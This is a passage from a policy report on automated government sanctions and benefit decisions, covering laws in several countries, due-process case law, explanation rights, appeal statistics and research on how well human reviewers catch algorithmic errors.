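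Her objection mainly concerns the contract exception, so the proposal would have mattered more to lenders and online platforms than to benefits agencies. It may not survive. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital-rights groups, reported that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change to the structure of Article 22. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes GDPR changes on matters such as data breaches and excessive requests for information, but none to Article 22. The law could still change, because negotiations with the European Parliament begin only once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

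### One signature for a whole batch

The automated garnishee orders in New South Wales show how hard it is to add human review to an automated system later. Under state law, the fines commissioner "may" order a bank to hand over a debtor's money. At first, Revenue NSW, the state revenue office, let its system select debtors and issue the orders without a decision by an official. In 2019 it began having an official authorise the orders in bulk. The NSW Ombudsman later published legal advice that even the revised process might be unlawful, because approving a file of debtors is different from considering whether to take a particular person's money.

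If an official spent half an hour on a file of 5,000 orders, each debtor would get about a third of a second, which is too little time for anyone to consider hardship. A batch check is therefore not human review of any individual case. It is still a reasonable safeguard against the correlated errors described earlier, because the official could notice that the file was twice its usual size or that half of the debtors had the same address.

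Under Article 22 or the British test, a decision approved by batch signature probably still counts as fully automated, so the person gets the protections that apply to such decisions. Under a statute that gives an official discretion, the problem is more basic, because the official may not have exercised that discretion at all.

### A letter that was not a decision

The Federal Court of Australia took that idea further in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The tax office had told Mr Pintarich by letter that he could clear his debt by paying a lump sum of about A$839,000, which included interest. He paid, but the tax office later demanded more interest and explained that the letter had been a mistake. An official had entered some details into a template system, which generated the letter, and nobody had decided to waive the rest.

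The judges sided with the tax office by two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like a decision, but it did not result from such a process. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision must keep up with how governments now work. In his view, people should be able to rely on a computer's output if an agency sends it out as its own conclusion.

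The GDPR gives people extra protection when no human is involved in a decision, but under the majority's approach, Mr Pintarich lost protection because no official had thought about the letter. Someone who receives an automated penalty might use the same reasoning to argue that the penalty has no legal force. But courts can often review only "decisions", so the agency might reply that there is nothing to review.

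Australian statutes often treat a program's output as the decision of a named office-holder. The social security legislation, for example, lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the head's own. This gives people a decision they can appeal and an official who is formally responsible for it, but it does not mean that anyone has considered their case.

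### Does discretion need a mind?

If a law says that an agency "may" seize a debtor's money, the legislature has left someone to consider whether it should. Courts in Britain and Australia have long held that an official with a discretion must be willing to consider the individual case, and must not apply a policy so rigidly that exceptions become impossible. The objection to automating such decisions is that a program can apply only the exceptions that somebody has listed. It cannot take into account that the money in an account came from relatives who were paying for a funeral, unless it has a field for that information.

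Defenders of automation reply that officials rarely exercise discretion without guidance. Agencies write policies to treat similar people alike, and courts generally accept this. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that agencies should use rules to confine and structure officials' discretion, because unguided power produces arbitrary results. The gap between the two Miami asylum judges supports his argument. If a policy says to leave every debtor a minimum balance and to spare people on a disability pension, a program may apply it more reliably than a tired official.

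An agency has good reason to automate the parts of a decision that people can foresee, but automation causes problems in the cases they can't. Suppose an agency is collecting 10,000 debts, and its policy handles 9,600 of them properly. The other 400 debtors have good reasons to be spared that the policy does not mention. The agency may plan to send unusual cases to an official, but the program will miss most of these 400 because the facts that make them unusual are not in its data. The agency can find them only by asking people before it takes their money.

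An agency could also use the program only to spare people, and have an official make each decision to seize money. The official might then notice an exception that nobody foresaw.

Legal systems have not settled when a decision can be made without human review. The Dutch Supreme Court overruled judges who thought that automatic inspection fines left too little room for special circumstances. Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepts algorithms even for discretionary decisions, but requires that a person be able to check and reject the result. This is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR, which allows full automation wherever a law authorises it with safeguards.

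### Limits in Germany, France and Finland

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, which is the freedom to make a judgment that courts will not fully re-examine. The act also requires authorities to consider relevant facts that a person raises and the automated process would miss. Under separate rules for tax assessments, the tax authority's risk-management system must also select some cases at random for officials to examine fully.

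The limit in Germany's section 35a is clear, but it does not separate easy questions from hard ones. It can be hard to establish whether two people live together as a couple, even where the law gives the agency no discretion about what follows. Robodebt's calculation also left no room for discretion, so section 35a would not have required a person to make it. The section would have required Australia to pass a law authorising the automation, which might have drawn attention to the formula.

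A 2018 French law allowed agencies to base some administrative decisions about individuals solely on an algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, upheld it with conditions, including that the agency must understand its system well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it handled their case. The council therefore concluded that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

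This does not ban all learned models. An agency could train a model, test it and then keep it fixed until officials approve a new version. But it would still have to explain the model's result in detail, which is much harder for a model with thousands of learned weights than for a benefit formula. The council also barred agencies from relying solely on an algorithm whose operating principles they cannot disclose without revealing protected secrets. Governments often want to keep fraud-detection methods secret, so this condition may restrict automated sanctions more than the condition on self-revision.

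Finland has the strictest limit on the technology used. Under legislation that took effect in 2023, the program must follow rules that people wrote in advance based on the law, so a machine-learning model cannot decide the outcome. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the parts that do. The person must also be able to have an official reconsider the decision free of charge, unless the authority has granted everything they asked for.

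Applied to four examples, the three sets of limits give roughly these results:

| Automated decision | Germany | France | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a benefit when a required certificate expires | Allowed if a law provides for it | Allowed if the agency can explain it | Allowed, with free reconsideration |
| Seize money where the law says "may" | Not allowed | Not ruled out by the discretion alone | Only if an official has weighed the case |
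| Impose a debt using a fixed learned model | No specific rule on learned models | Only if the agency can explain the result in detail | Not allowed |
| Impose a debt using a model that revises itself unsupervised | No specific rule on learned models | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Finland's approach seems the most suitable of the three for sanctions, because it covers both the kind of judgment involved and the kind of program. Its drawback is that an agency must use a written rule even where a learned model would make fewer mistakes, though the agency could still use the model to choose which cases officials examine. None of the three approaches guarantees that the written rule is correct. A Finnish official could write income averaging as a short rule, and it would appear to be one that a computer may apply until somebody compared it with the benefits legislation.

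### One tax penalty in eleven legal systems

A comparative study put the same facts to experts in eleven legal systems. *Case 5* (Zußner, Wang and other contributors, 2026) sets out those facts. A Mrs Lupin receives a demand for extra tax for 2022 and a penalty for alleged fraud. A data-mining program trained on historical records flagged her, although her income and tax were the same as in 2021. The tax authority can explain the demand only by pointing to the program.

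Mrs Lupin would probably win almost everywhere, but for different reasons. The table draws on the experts' answers and on De Bellis's comparison in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*.

| Main problem with the demand | Legal system |
|---|---|
| The authority gave no adequate reasons | Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK |
| The authority did not prove its claim | Estonia, France, Germany |
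| Either of these, or no human verification | China |
| No human intervention, or no adequate reasons if a person was involved | The EU's own institutions |
| The tax was wrong, and the court must establish the facts itself | Austria |
| The decision was arbitrary, though a full rehearing in court is unlikely | The United States |

In most of these legal systems, Mrs Lupin does not need a special law about computers. An official who demanded money on a hunch and could not explain it would lose for the same reasons. The German answer is especially strict about evidence. The tax court would not accept the program's flag as enough to justify the extra tax, and in the fraud case the flag would have no value as evidence. The MiDAS fraud findings would have had great difficulty meeting that standard.

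China has one of the few legal systems in the study with an explicit rule about human checks. Its Administrative Punishment Law requires agencies to review records from electronic monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, before using them as evidence for a penalty. The Chinese expert argues by analogy that a court should apply this rule to the tax program, but does not report that any court has done so.

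The expert on EU law bases the EU's rule against full automation on a principle of human intervention in recent Court of Justice judgments, while De Bellis attributes it to the EU's AI Act. Both say that the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, would not apply to this program because of an exception for detecting financial fraud. The case law is therefore the more convincing source. But because Article 22 contains exceptions, it would be too strong to say that EU law generally prohibits fully automated decisions.

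The effect of winning can also differ between countries. Courts in Germany, France and Austria could set the correct amount of tax themselves. A UK court would cancel the demand and leave the authority to decide again. A Dutch court could let the authority repair its reasoning while the case continued, so Mrs Lupin might win on the missing reasons and then receive the same demand with better ones. That is fair if she owes the money, but if she doesn't, she has to start arguing again.

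The facts also make the case unusually easy. Mrs Lupin filed an identical tax return the year before, and the authority offers no explanation, whereas most agencies could at least name the two records that disagreed. The experts were also predicting how courts would rule, and Mrs Lupin has already brought a case, which most people do not do.

De Bellis's second example is closer to the benefit cases in this report. A program flags an unemployed man as a possible fraudster, and he must prove that he is unemployed or repay his benefits with a penalty. Without that proof, a German court would not cancel the demand for repayment, although the prosecution would still have to prove fraud. An American court would be less likely to find a breach of due process than in cases where a system had demanded payment at once, because the man had a chance to send documents. In both countries, asking for proof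 first somewhat strengthens the agency's legal position, but the law gives much less help to someone who never received the letter.

### Current moves in Australia and New Zealand

Governments have continued to automate more decisions about care and benefits since the scandals of the 2010s. Australia's new home care system for older people began in November 2025. An assessor meets each person and records their needs, and a computerised tool then calculates a classification that determines their funding. Assessors could not override the result, even if they thought it was plainly wrong for that person.

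The government wanted a standard tool for consistency, so that two people with the same needs would get the same support wherever they lived. That is a serious reason, because inconsistent decisions are unjust here just as they are in asylum cases. But the formula treats the judgment of a trained assessor, who has seen the applicant's home, only as data. The assessor has no authority to change the outcome, so this is not human review. Allowing assessors to override the formula if they gave written reasons would keep most of the consistency. It would also give the department a list of cases in which assessors thought the formula had failed, which it could use to improve the formula.

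The line between calculation and judgment also matters for an Australian bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. The bill deals with "evaluative determinations". In administrative law, an evaluative decision requires somebody to weigh the facts against an open standard. A form may record whether a person can dress without help as a yes or no, but it is much harder to record how much help is reasonable for someone who can manage on good days that way. A program can replace the second question with the first without anybody noticing. The federal government has separately begun work, led by the Attorney-General, on general rules for automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

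New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill was due for its first reading on 29 May 2026. The Green Party (2026), which opposes the bill, says it would allow automation for "any and all decisions on benefits". The party argues that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs to buy food that week, and cites Robodebt as a warning. It wants the government to spend more on caseworkers and income support instead.

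The government presents the bill as modernisation, as its title indicates. Automatic approvals could help claimants, as the Medicaid renewals do. The Green Party describes what the bill would permit, and the welfare ministry might choose to automate only simple decisions. But a power this broad would leave that choice to the ministry, and a later government could use the power differently without returning to parliament.

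Robodebt is a fair warning in one respect, because a formula can be wrong even if the law authorises automation. Parliament could reduce the risk by letting a program grant or renew a benefit by itself, but requiring an official to examine the case before the ministry refuses a claim, stops a payment or raises a debt.

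## Notice, reasons and the right to contest a sanction

Where the law lets a computer impose a sanction by itself, people depend on being able to contest the result. To overturn a wrong classification, a person must receive notice, see the data and rule behind the decision, have time to respond, and reach a decision-maker who can change the outcome. The agency also has to suspend enforcement until the challenge is decided, or the person may lose their home before winning.

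Even an excellent tribunal doesn't help people who never receive notice of their sanction. Suppose a system wrongly sanctions 1,000 people, all of whom would contest the sanction if they could, and each step from notice to appeal works for 80 percent of the people who reach it. Then 800 people would get past the first step and 640 past the second.

| What the person needs | Where it was missing | People who can still succeed |
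|---|---|---|
| Notice that arrives | Michigan's fraud findings in 2014 | 800 |
| The data and rule used | Robodebt's letters | 640 |
| Time to find the evidence | Robodebt's requests for payslips from years earlier | 512 |
| A decision-maker who can change the result | Australia's home care assessments | 410 |

Each step works for most people, but 590 of the 1,000 remain sanctioned.

### A hearing before the payments stop

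The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments in New York City. The city let recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could argue their case in person only afterwards. The Court held that the hearing must come first. The city had to give its reasons, let recipients present evidence orally and question hostile witnesses, and leave the decision to an impartial official who relied only on the law and the evidence at the hearing. The judges thought written objections were unrealistic for most recipients, who lacked the education to argue a case on paper.

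The hearing had to come before benefits stopped because welfare paid for food and rent, and a family without it would have to contest the decision while struggling to eat. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion article on automated benefit decisions, gives an extreme example of a late remedy. In 2009 Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed a recertification appointment while she was in hospital, and she won her appeal the day after she died.

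The Court required less in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge received disability benefits, and the agency told him that it planned to stop them after it had sent him a questionnaire and obtained medical reports. He could reply in writing, but he could get a hearing only after the payments ended. The Court held that this was enough, and set out a test with three factors:

- **The private interest.** How much does the person stand to lose?
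- **The risk of error.** How likely is the existing procedure to produce a wrong decision, and how much would an extra safeguard help?
- **The government's interest.** What would the safeguard cost in money and administrative work?

Disability benefits are not based on financial need, so the majority assumed that people who lost them could often turn to other income or to welfare. The majority also regarded specialists' medical reports as reliable evidence that a person could dispute in writing. The first assumption did not hold for Eldridge. Justice Brennan noted in his dissent that the family had lost its home to foreclosure and that its furniture had been repossessed.

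### Applying the test to an automated cancellation

The Mathews test can work as a comparison of costs, although the Court did not write it as a formula. An extra safeguard is worth having when:

**Wrongful sanctions prevented × harm of each one > cost of the safeguard**

The example agency's system flags 28,800 people, of whom 19,800 have done nothing wrong. The agency could cancel payments as soon as the system flags someone, but it would be safer to write to each person, wait a month, and have an official check the file and any reply. If each check costs £40, the checks cost about £1.15 million. Paying the 9,000 violators for another month, at £117 each, adds £1.05 million. If the officials clear nine in ten of the innocent people, they prevent 17,820 wrongful cancellations at a cost of about £124 each. Losing an income without warning usually does a family more harm than that, so the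 safeguard is worth its cost.

If the system's precision were 99 percent, only 288 of the 28,800 people would be innocent. The same safeguard would then cost about £17,000 for each wrongful cancellation it prevented, and the agency could fairly argue that a letter and a quick appeal were enough. The amount of process a claimant is due may therefore depend on a figure that only the agency can measure. A court could respond by presuming a high risk of error if an agency has never measured its system's precision.

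A database match is weaker evidence than the medical reports in Mathews, although government lawyers might compare the two because both are routine records made by people with no stake in the outcome. A specialist's report directly addresses whether someone is disabled, whereas a travel record is only indirect evidence of where someone lives, and HMRC's match was wrong more often than right.

### Contesting the rule as well as the decision

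Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that the Mathews test undervalues safeguards for automated systems. Investigating a program is expensive for a single dispute, but correcting a fault helps everyone it affects. Spending £50,000 on an expert would be unreasonable for one family's £1,400 of Child Benefit, but if the program had wronged 5,000 families in the same way, the expert would cost £10 per family.

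Citron argues more broadly that automation blurs the line between making rules and deciding cases. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule for comment, and they often have to offer a hearing when they decide an individual's case. A programmer who translates a policy into code can change the policy without either step. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. Among other errors, the system denied Medicaid to some patients with breast or cervical cancer because of financial limits that were not in the law.

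An ordinary hearing could easily miss such a fault, because the hearing officer might check only whether the computer had the right facts about the person. Citron recommends that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain how far they relied on the computer. She also wants agencies to test their software, publish its source code and avoid automating policies that call for discretion. The audit trail seems the most useful for someone facing a sanction, since without it even a sympathetic official may not be able to tell which rule the program applied.

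### Checking a match before acting on it

The US already has a rule of this kind for database matches. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency that wants to reduce or stop a federal benefit because of a match must normally verify the information independently first. It must also send the person its findings and allow time to contest them, which is 30 days unless the benefit programme sets another period. If the match concerns income or assets, the agency has to confirm:

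- how much money or property was involved
- whether the person could actually use it
- when the person had it

The last requirement would have stopped Robodebt, which relied on annual pay figures.

The Act lets an agency's data integrity board waive independent verification of some benefit payment records if the board is highly confident that they are accurate. The Act covers only matches that involve federal records, so it does not restrict a state that compares two of its own databases.

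The Contrarian argues that agencies satisfy such laws in form only, by sending a code as the "reason", and that the laws are enforced only when somebody sues. The article doesn't measure how often this happens, but it gives an example. In late 2022 Robert Austin was living in a car in El Paso with his young daughter when Texas wrongly refused them food stamps and Medicaid. He called repeatedly but never reached anyone who could explain why. Legal aid lawyers later traced the refusal to the state's automated eligibility system, which had wrongly refused thousands of people.

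### An explanation that a person can use

The leading European case on giving reasons, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a phone company refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. It refused because a credit assessor's computer had rated her a poor risk. The assessor told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and its explanation even suggested that she was creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that she had not received a proper explanation, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and the European judgment came more than five years later.

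The Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation exists to help the person contest the decision, so it must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. It may be acceptable to explain how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result.

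The assessor had also claimed that its method was a trade secret, which under Austrian law was generally enough to refuse access. The court rejected this general rule. A company that wants to keep information secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

The same right applies to automated decisions by public bodies. If it had covered HMRC's travel match, HMRC could have written: "We have a record of you leaving the UK on 3 August but no record of you returning. We would not have opened this enquiry if we had a record of you returning within 12 weeks." A claimant who had come home by ferry would then know what evidence to send.

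An accurate statement about what would have changed the result can still hide a bad rule. In the Robodebt example, someone with annual pay of A$26,000 received a false debt of A$5,525. The department could truthfully have told this person that annual pay of A$3,900 or less would have produced no debt, since that is A$150 a fortnight. Nobody could tell from this that the debt was false. If the department had instead explained that it had spread the annual pay evenly across all 26 fortnights, most people who had worked only half the year would have seen the mistake.

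### Access to the source code

A person who can read an explanation may still be unable to tell whether the program follows the law. *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025), a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, concerned BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for an electricity discount. The discount was meant for about 5 million households, according to FSFE (2026), a European free-software organisation. Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018 so that BOSCO could reassess them. Faults in the program affected thousands of vulnerable people.

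Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, asked the government for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, and two lower courts agreed with that exception. The courts thought the code was protected intellectual property and that publishing it would help attackers reach connected databases. BOSCO's own database recorded applicants' incomes, disabilities and whether they were victims of gender violence.

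One of those courts, the Audiencia Nacional, also accepted the government's argument that the software was only a tool. An applicant could still challenge the resulting decision, and its legality would depend on the legislation, whatever the program did. Someone who suspects an error and can afford to sue can bring that challenge. But if the same error affects thousands of applicants, each sees only their own refusal, and perhaps none realises that the program is at fault.

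In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court overturned the lower courts' rulings and held that the government should provide the code. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration.

The security objection deserves more weight than the argument that software is only a tool. Civio had proposed a compromise in which it would see only the part of the code that decides eligibility, so that it could check the conditions there against those in the law. For a benefit whose conditions are already public, this would be a low-risk way to find errors. Publishing the signals that a fraud-detection model uses would be riskier, since people could learn to avoid them.

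CK needed an explanation in plain language, and a formula would have been of little use to her. Civio wanted to check the program on behalf of everyone who applied. Agencies should explain decisions to the people affected and let outsiders check the program, though neither is a complete check. For example, source code would not have revealed the gaps in HMRC's travel records, because the program could have processed those records exactly as its designers intended.

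### What visa applicants in Canada could find out

An agency can publish a lot about a system without helping the people it affects. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares official documents about Canada's triage system for visitor visas with 3,227 posts from five Reddit immigration forums. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible, but officers make every refusal.

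The system appears fairly open. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model, a decision tree, and praised its transparency. The immigration department published an impact assessment with 65 questions about risk, only nine of which call for a long written answer. The assessment rates the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact".

Applicants on the forums were still guessing why officers had refused them. One user said a friend had planned to spend about four hours in Canada on the way to Japan and had reported having C$1,500 for the stop. The refusal letter called the friend's assets "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel", and the user asked whether C$1,500 was really not enough. Other users suggested evidence based on their own cases, such as property documents or an employer's letter. An applicant who follows such advice may spend months answering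 an objection the officer never had.

Only about 5 percent of the posts, roughly 160, concerned these visas, and the researchers do not treat them as representative. People who were refused a visa also have more reason to post than people who got one. Officers made all the refusals, so the posts are not evidence that the triage system caused any of them. The posts do suggest that officials can give reasons as unhelpful as a computer's, so people still need a specific explanation when an official is involved.

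### South Africa's relief grant

The South African government created its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month to about 8 million people. From April 2022, people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, checked applicants against government databases and asked banks whether money had come into the applicants' accounts. The current income limit is R624 a month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received on someone else's behalf.

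Applicants had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, again only online. According to the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), they could not submit evidence that they had left out of the original application. Suppose a woman with no income receives R1,000 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The bank check finds the R1,000, and SASSA rejects her application. She can't show the tribunal her brother's message or the pharmacy receipt, so it sees the same R1,000 and has no reason to reach a different result.

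The National Treasury argued that no other method proved a person's income as reliably, and that a grant on this scale needed protection against fraud. It estimated that excluding loans and gifts from the income test could cost up to R60 billion more a year. It also argued that a wider appeal process could correct mistakes. With 14 million people applying in March 2023, a rough automatic check followed by a good appeal might have been a reasonable compromise, but the government's side conceded in court that the regulations did not allow new evidence on appeal, and the judge concluded that the procedure was too narrow.

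The High Court ruled against the government in January 2025. It found both the online-only system and the bank and database checks unlawful, according to *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), a statement by the Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two groups that brought the case. The court also required appeals to admit new evidence, according to *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken.

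These findings may be overturned on appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. According to allAfrica, the social development department later told a parliamentary committee that it could not finalise a new income-support policy until the court ruled.

The litigants claim that the databases have an error rate of 33 percent and that 99 percent of appeals fail, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). Both figures are widely reported but need care, and the outcome of the hearing is not yet known. In the High Court, the litigants had cited a similar estimate from a 2021 university report, which put wrongful rejections at 35 percent, or 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. The researchers inferred this largely from the age of the unemployment data, which were more than a year old, and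 did not count actual mistakes. Their figure is also a share of eligible people, not of rejections.

The 99 percent figure is even harder to interpret, because a tribunal that sees only the original information will reject nearly every appeal whether the original decisions were right or wrong. The litigants call the rate a warning sign, and it may well be one, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected people were eligible.

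### Why appeals do not measure error

Appeal figures can mislead even when the tribunal works well. Suppose an agency imposes 10,000 sanctions, of which 1,000 are wrong. Five percent of the people wrongly sanctioned appeal, and 60 percent of those win. One percent of the people correctly sanctioned also appeal, and all of them lose.

| | Sanctions | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
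| Wrong | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Correct | 9,000 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 | 30 |

The appeals correct 30 errors and leave 970 uncorrected. A critic could report that 21 percent of appeals succeed (30 ÷ 140), and the agency could reply that it reversed only 0.3 percent of its sanctions, but the real error rate is 10 percent. The two sides in Mathews had a similar dispute, quoting reversal rates from 3.3 percent of all decisions to 58.6 percent of appealed decisions. The Supreme Court considered the figures relevant but did not base its decision on them.

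Nobody can work backwards from the appeals to the error rate without knowing who appeals. Let e be the error rate, a the share of wronged people who appeal, w the share of those who win, and c the share of correctly sanctioned people who appeal. If every correctly sanctioned person who appeals loses, then:

**Success rate of appeals = (e × a × w) ÷ [(e × a) + (1 − e) × c]**

The agency can observe the success rate but does not know a, w or c, so very different systems can produce the same 140 appeals and 30 successes. This table shows examples with w fixed at 60 percent.

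| Wrong sanctions out of 10,000 | Wronged people who appeal | Others who appeal | Errors left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | 0.9% | 170 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 1% | 970 |
| 4,000 | 1.25% | 1.5% | 3,970 |

In Michigan, the appeal results were close to the failure rate that reviewers later found, but nobody could have known this before the review. To estimate an error rate, an agency has to re-decide a random sample of cases, including those of people who never complained.

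Better notice can make an agency's appeal record look worse. If clearer letters raised the share of wronged people who appealed from 5 to 20 percent, the number of corrected errors would rise from 30 to 120 and the success rate of appeals from 21 to 41 percent, even though the system made the same number of mistakes. Managers who treat successful appeals as a sign of failure therefore give their staff a reason to leave confusing letters unchanged.

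## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Appeals help only the people who make them, so in the last section's example, 970 of 1,000 wrongful sanctions were never corrected. An official who examines every case before the sanction takes effect can also protect people who would never complain, including those who never received the letter. How often officials stop wrongful sanctions depends on what information they can see, how much time they have and what happens to them if they disagree with the computer's decision.

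### The case for checking every sanction

An official can look up facts that the program lacks. HMRC wrongly suspended Child Benefit for roughly 14,400 entitled claimants. A late payroll check, using records that had been available from the start, cleared 5,327 of them, or 37 percent.

An official can also catch errors that rerunning the program would repeat, and can tell a manager when the same problem keeps coming up.

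Some lawyers value human review for its own sake. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the EU's AI Act, starts from European court judgments, including the SCHUFA case, that link human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions. On this view, someone about to lose their income is owed a person's attention even if the program is usually right, and review in name only doesn't meet that obligation.

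### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against this safeguard. Green, a scholar of technology policy, collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American tools that score defendants or families for risk. He sorted them by what they require of people.

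| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by computer | 20 | A token human step is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion over the final decision | 14 | People often override the computer when it is right |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients rarely help |

Human reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. People follow wrong advice and overlook problems that the computer fails to flag. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they actually were.

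Overriding the computer more often does not solve the problem. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green's central claim is that people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, whether or not they usually follow it.

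Under the policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers should understand the system, consider all the relevant information and have the power to disagree. Green finds little evidence that these measures work. In several experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

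Reviewers may miss errors because of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation. An agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes, even though judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that a reviewer makes a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing if they kept their discretion, and it upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was accurate enough.

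The reviewer can also take the blame for decisions made higher up. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. He had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

### Evidence before use

Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish a written justification before using an algorithm for important decisions, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He does not want agencies to remove the reviewers and leave the system running. His model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them.

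Under Green's proposal, the agency would first have to show that the algorithm should be used in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has proved in open testing. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, he would automate it mostly or entirely, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, only people should decide. In the remaining cases people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm if research shows that it improves their decisions.

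An agency that relies on people to check the algorithm would also have to show that they can do it. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the officials who will do the work. Green also suggests continued monitoring, because judges have changed how they use risk scores over time.

HMRC's travel match would have had trouble meeting this standard in 2025. The pilot had shown that 46 percent of matches were wrong, so HMRC would have needed evidence that its temporary staff could identify the wrong ones. Instead, HMRC removed the check that would have helped the staff most.

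### Replies to Green

Reviewers do sometimes catch errors, and Green himself cites an example. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers see a risk score when they decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Much of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't look up. Most of the sanctions in this report depend on facts that already exist, so a reviewer with access to them has an easier job than the judge. For example, an official can check whether a claimant came home from Portugal by searching the payroll records or telephoning her. This argument is weaker for a fraud score produced by a machine-learning model, because the official may not know what to look for.

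Defenders of human review can also argue that it should be compared with no review, since an official who catches half of the errors still helps the people those errors would have harmed. Green answers that the official's presence may be what allows the agency to launch a system it should have repaired or rejected. In Michigan, nearly half of the fraud findings in the later review were wrong, even though staff had probably been involved in most of them.

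In a policy brief, Walter (2023) argues, much as Green does, that people should supervise AI only where evidence shows they can prevent harm in the particular case. This is a sensible test for launching a system, but it would be a bad reason to remove human review from one that is already stopping people's payments. An agency that cannot show that its reviewers prevent harm should stop the automatic sanctions before ending the reviews.

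### Experiments with officials and other professionals

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

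| Participants | More likely to follow the algorithm than the expert? | More likely to follow advice that fits a stereotype? |
|---|---|---|
| 605 | No | Not tested |
| 904 | No | Yes |
| 1,345 civil servants | No | No |

In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

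The experiments found no automation bias, meaning that people followed the algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. They may still have followed both too often. The result for civil servants is encouraging, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination. Without a similar test from before the scandal, nobody can tell whether that is the reason or how long the effect will last.

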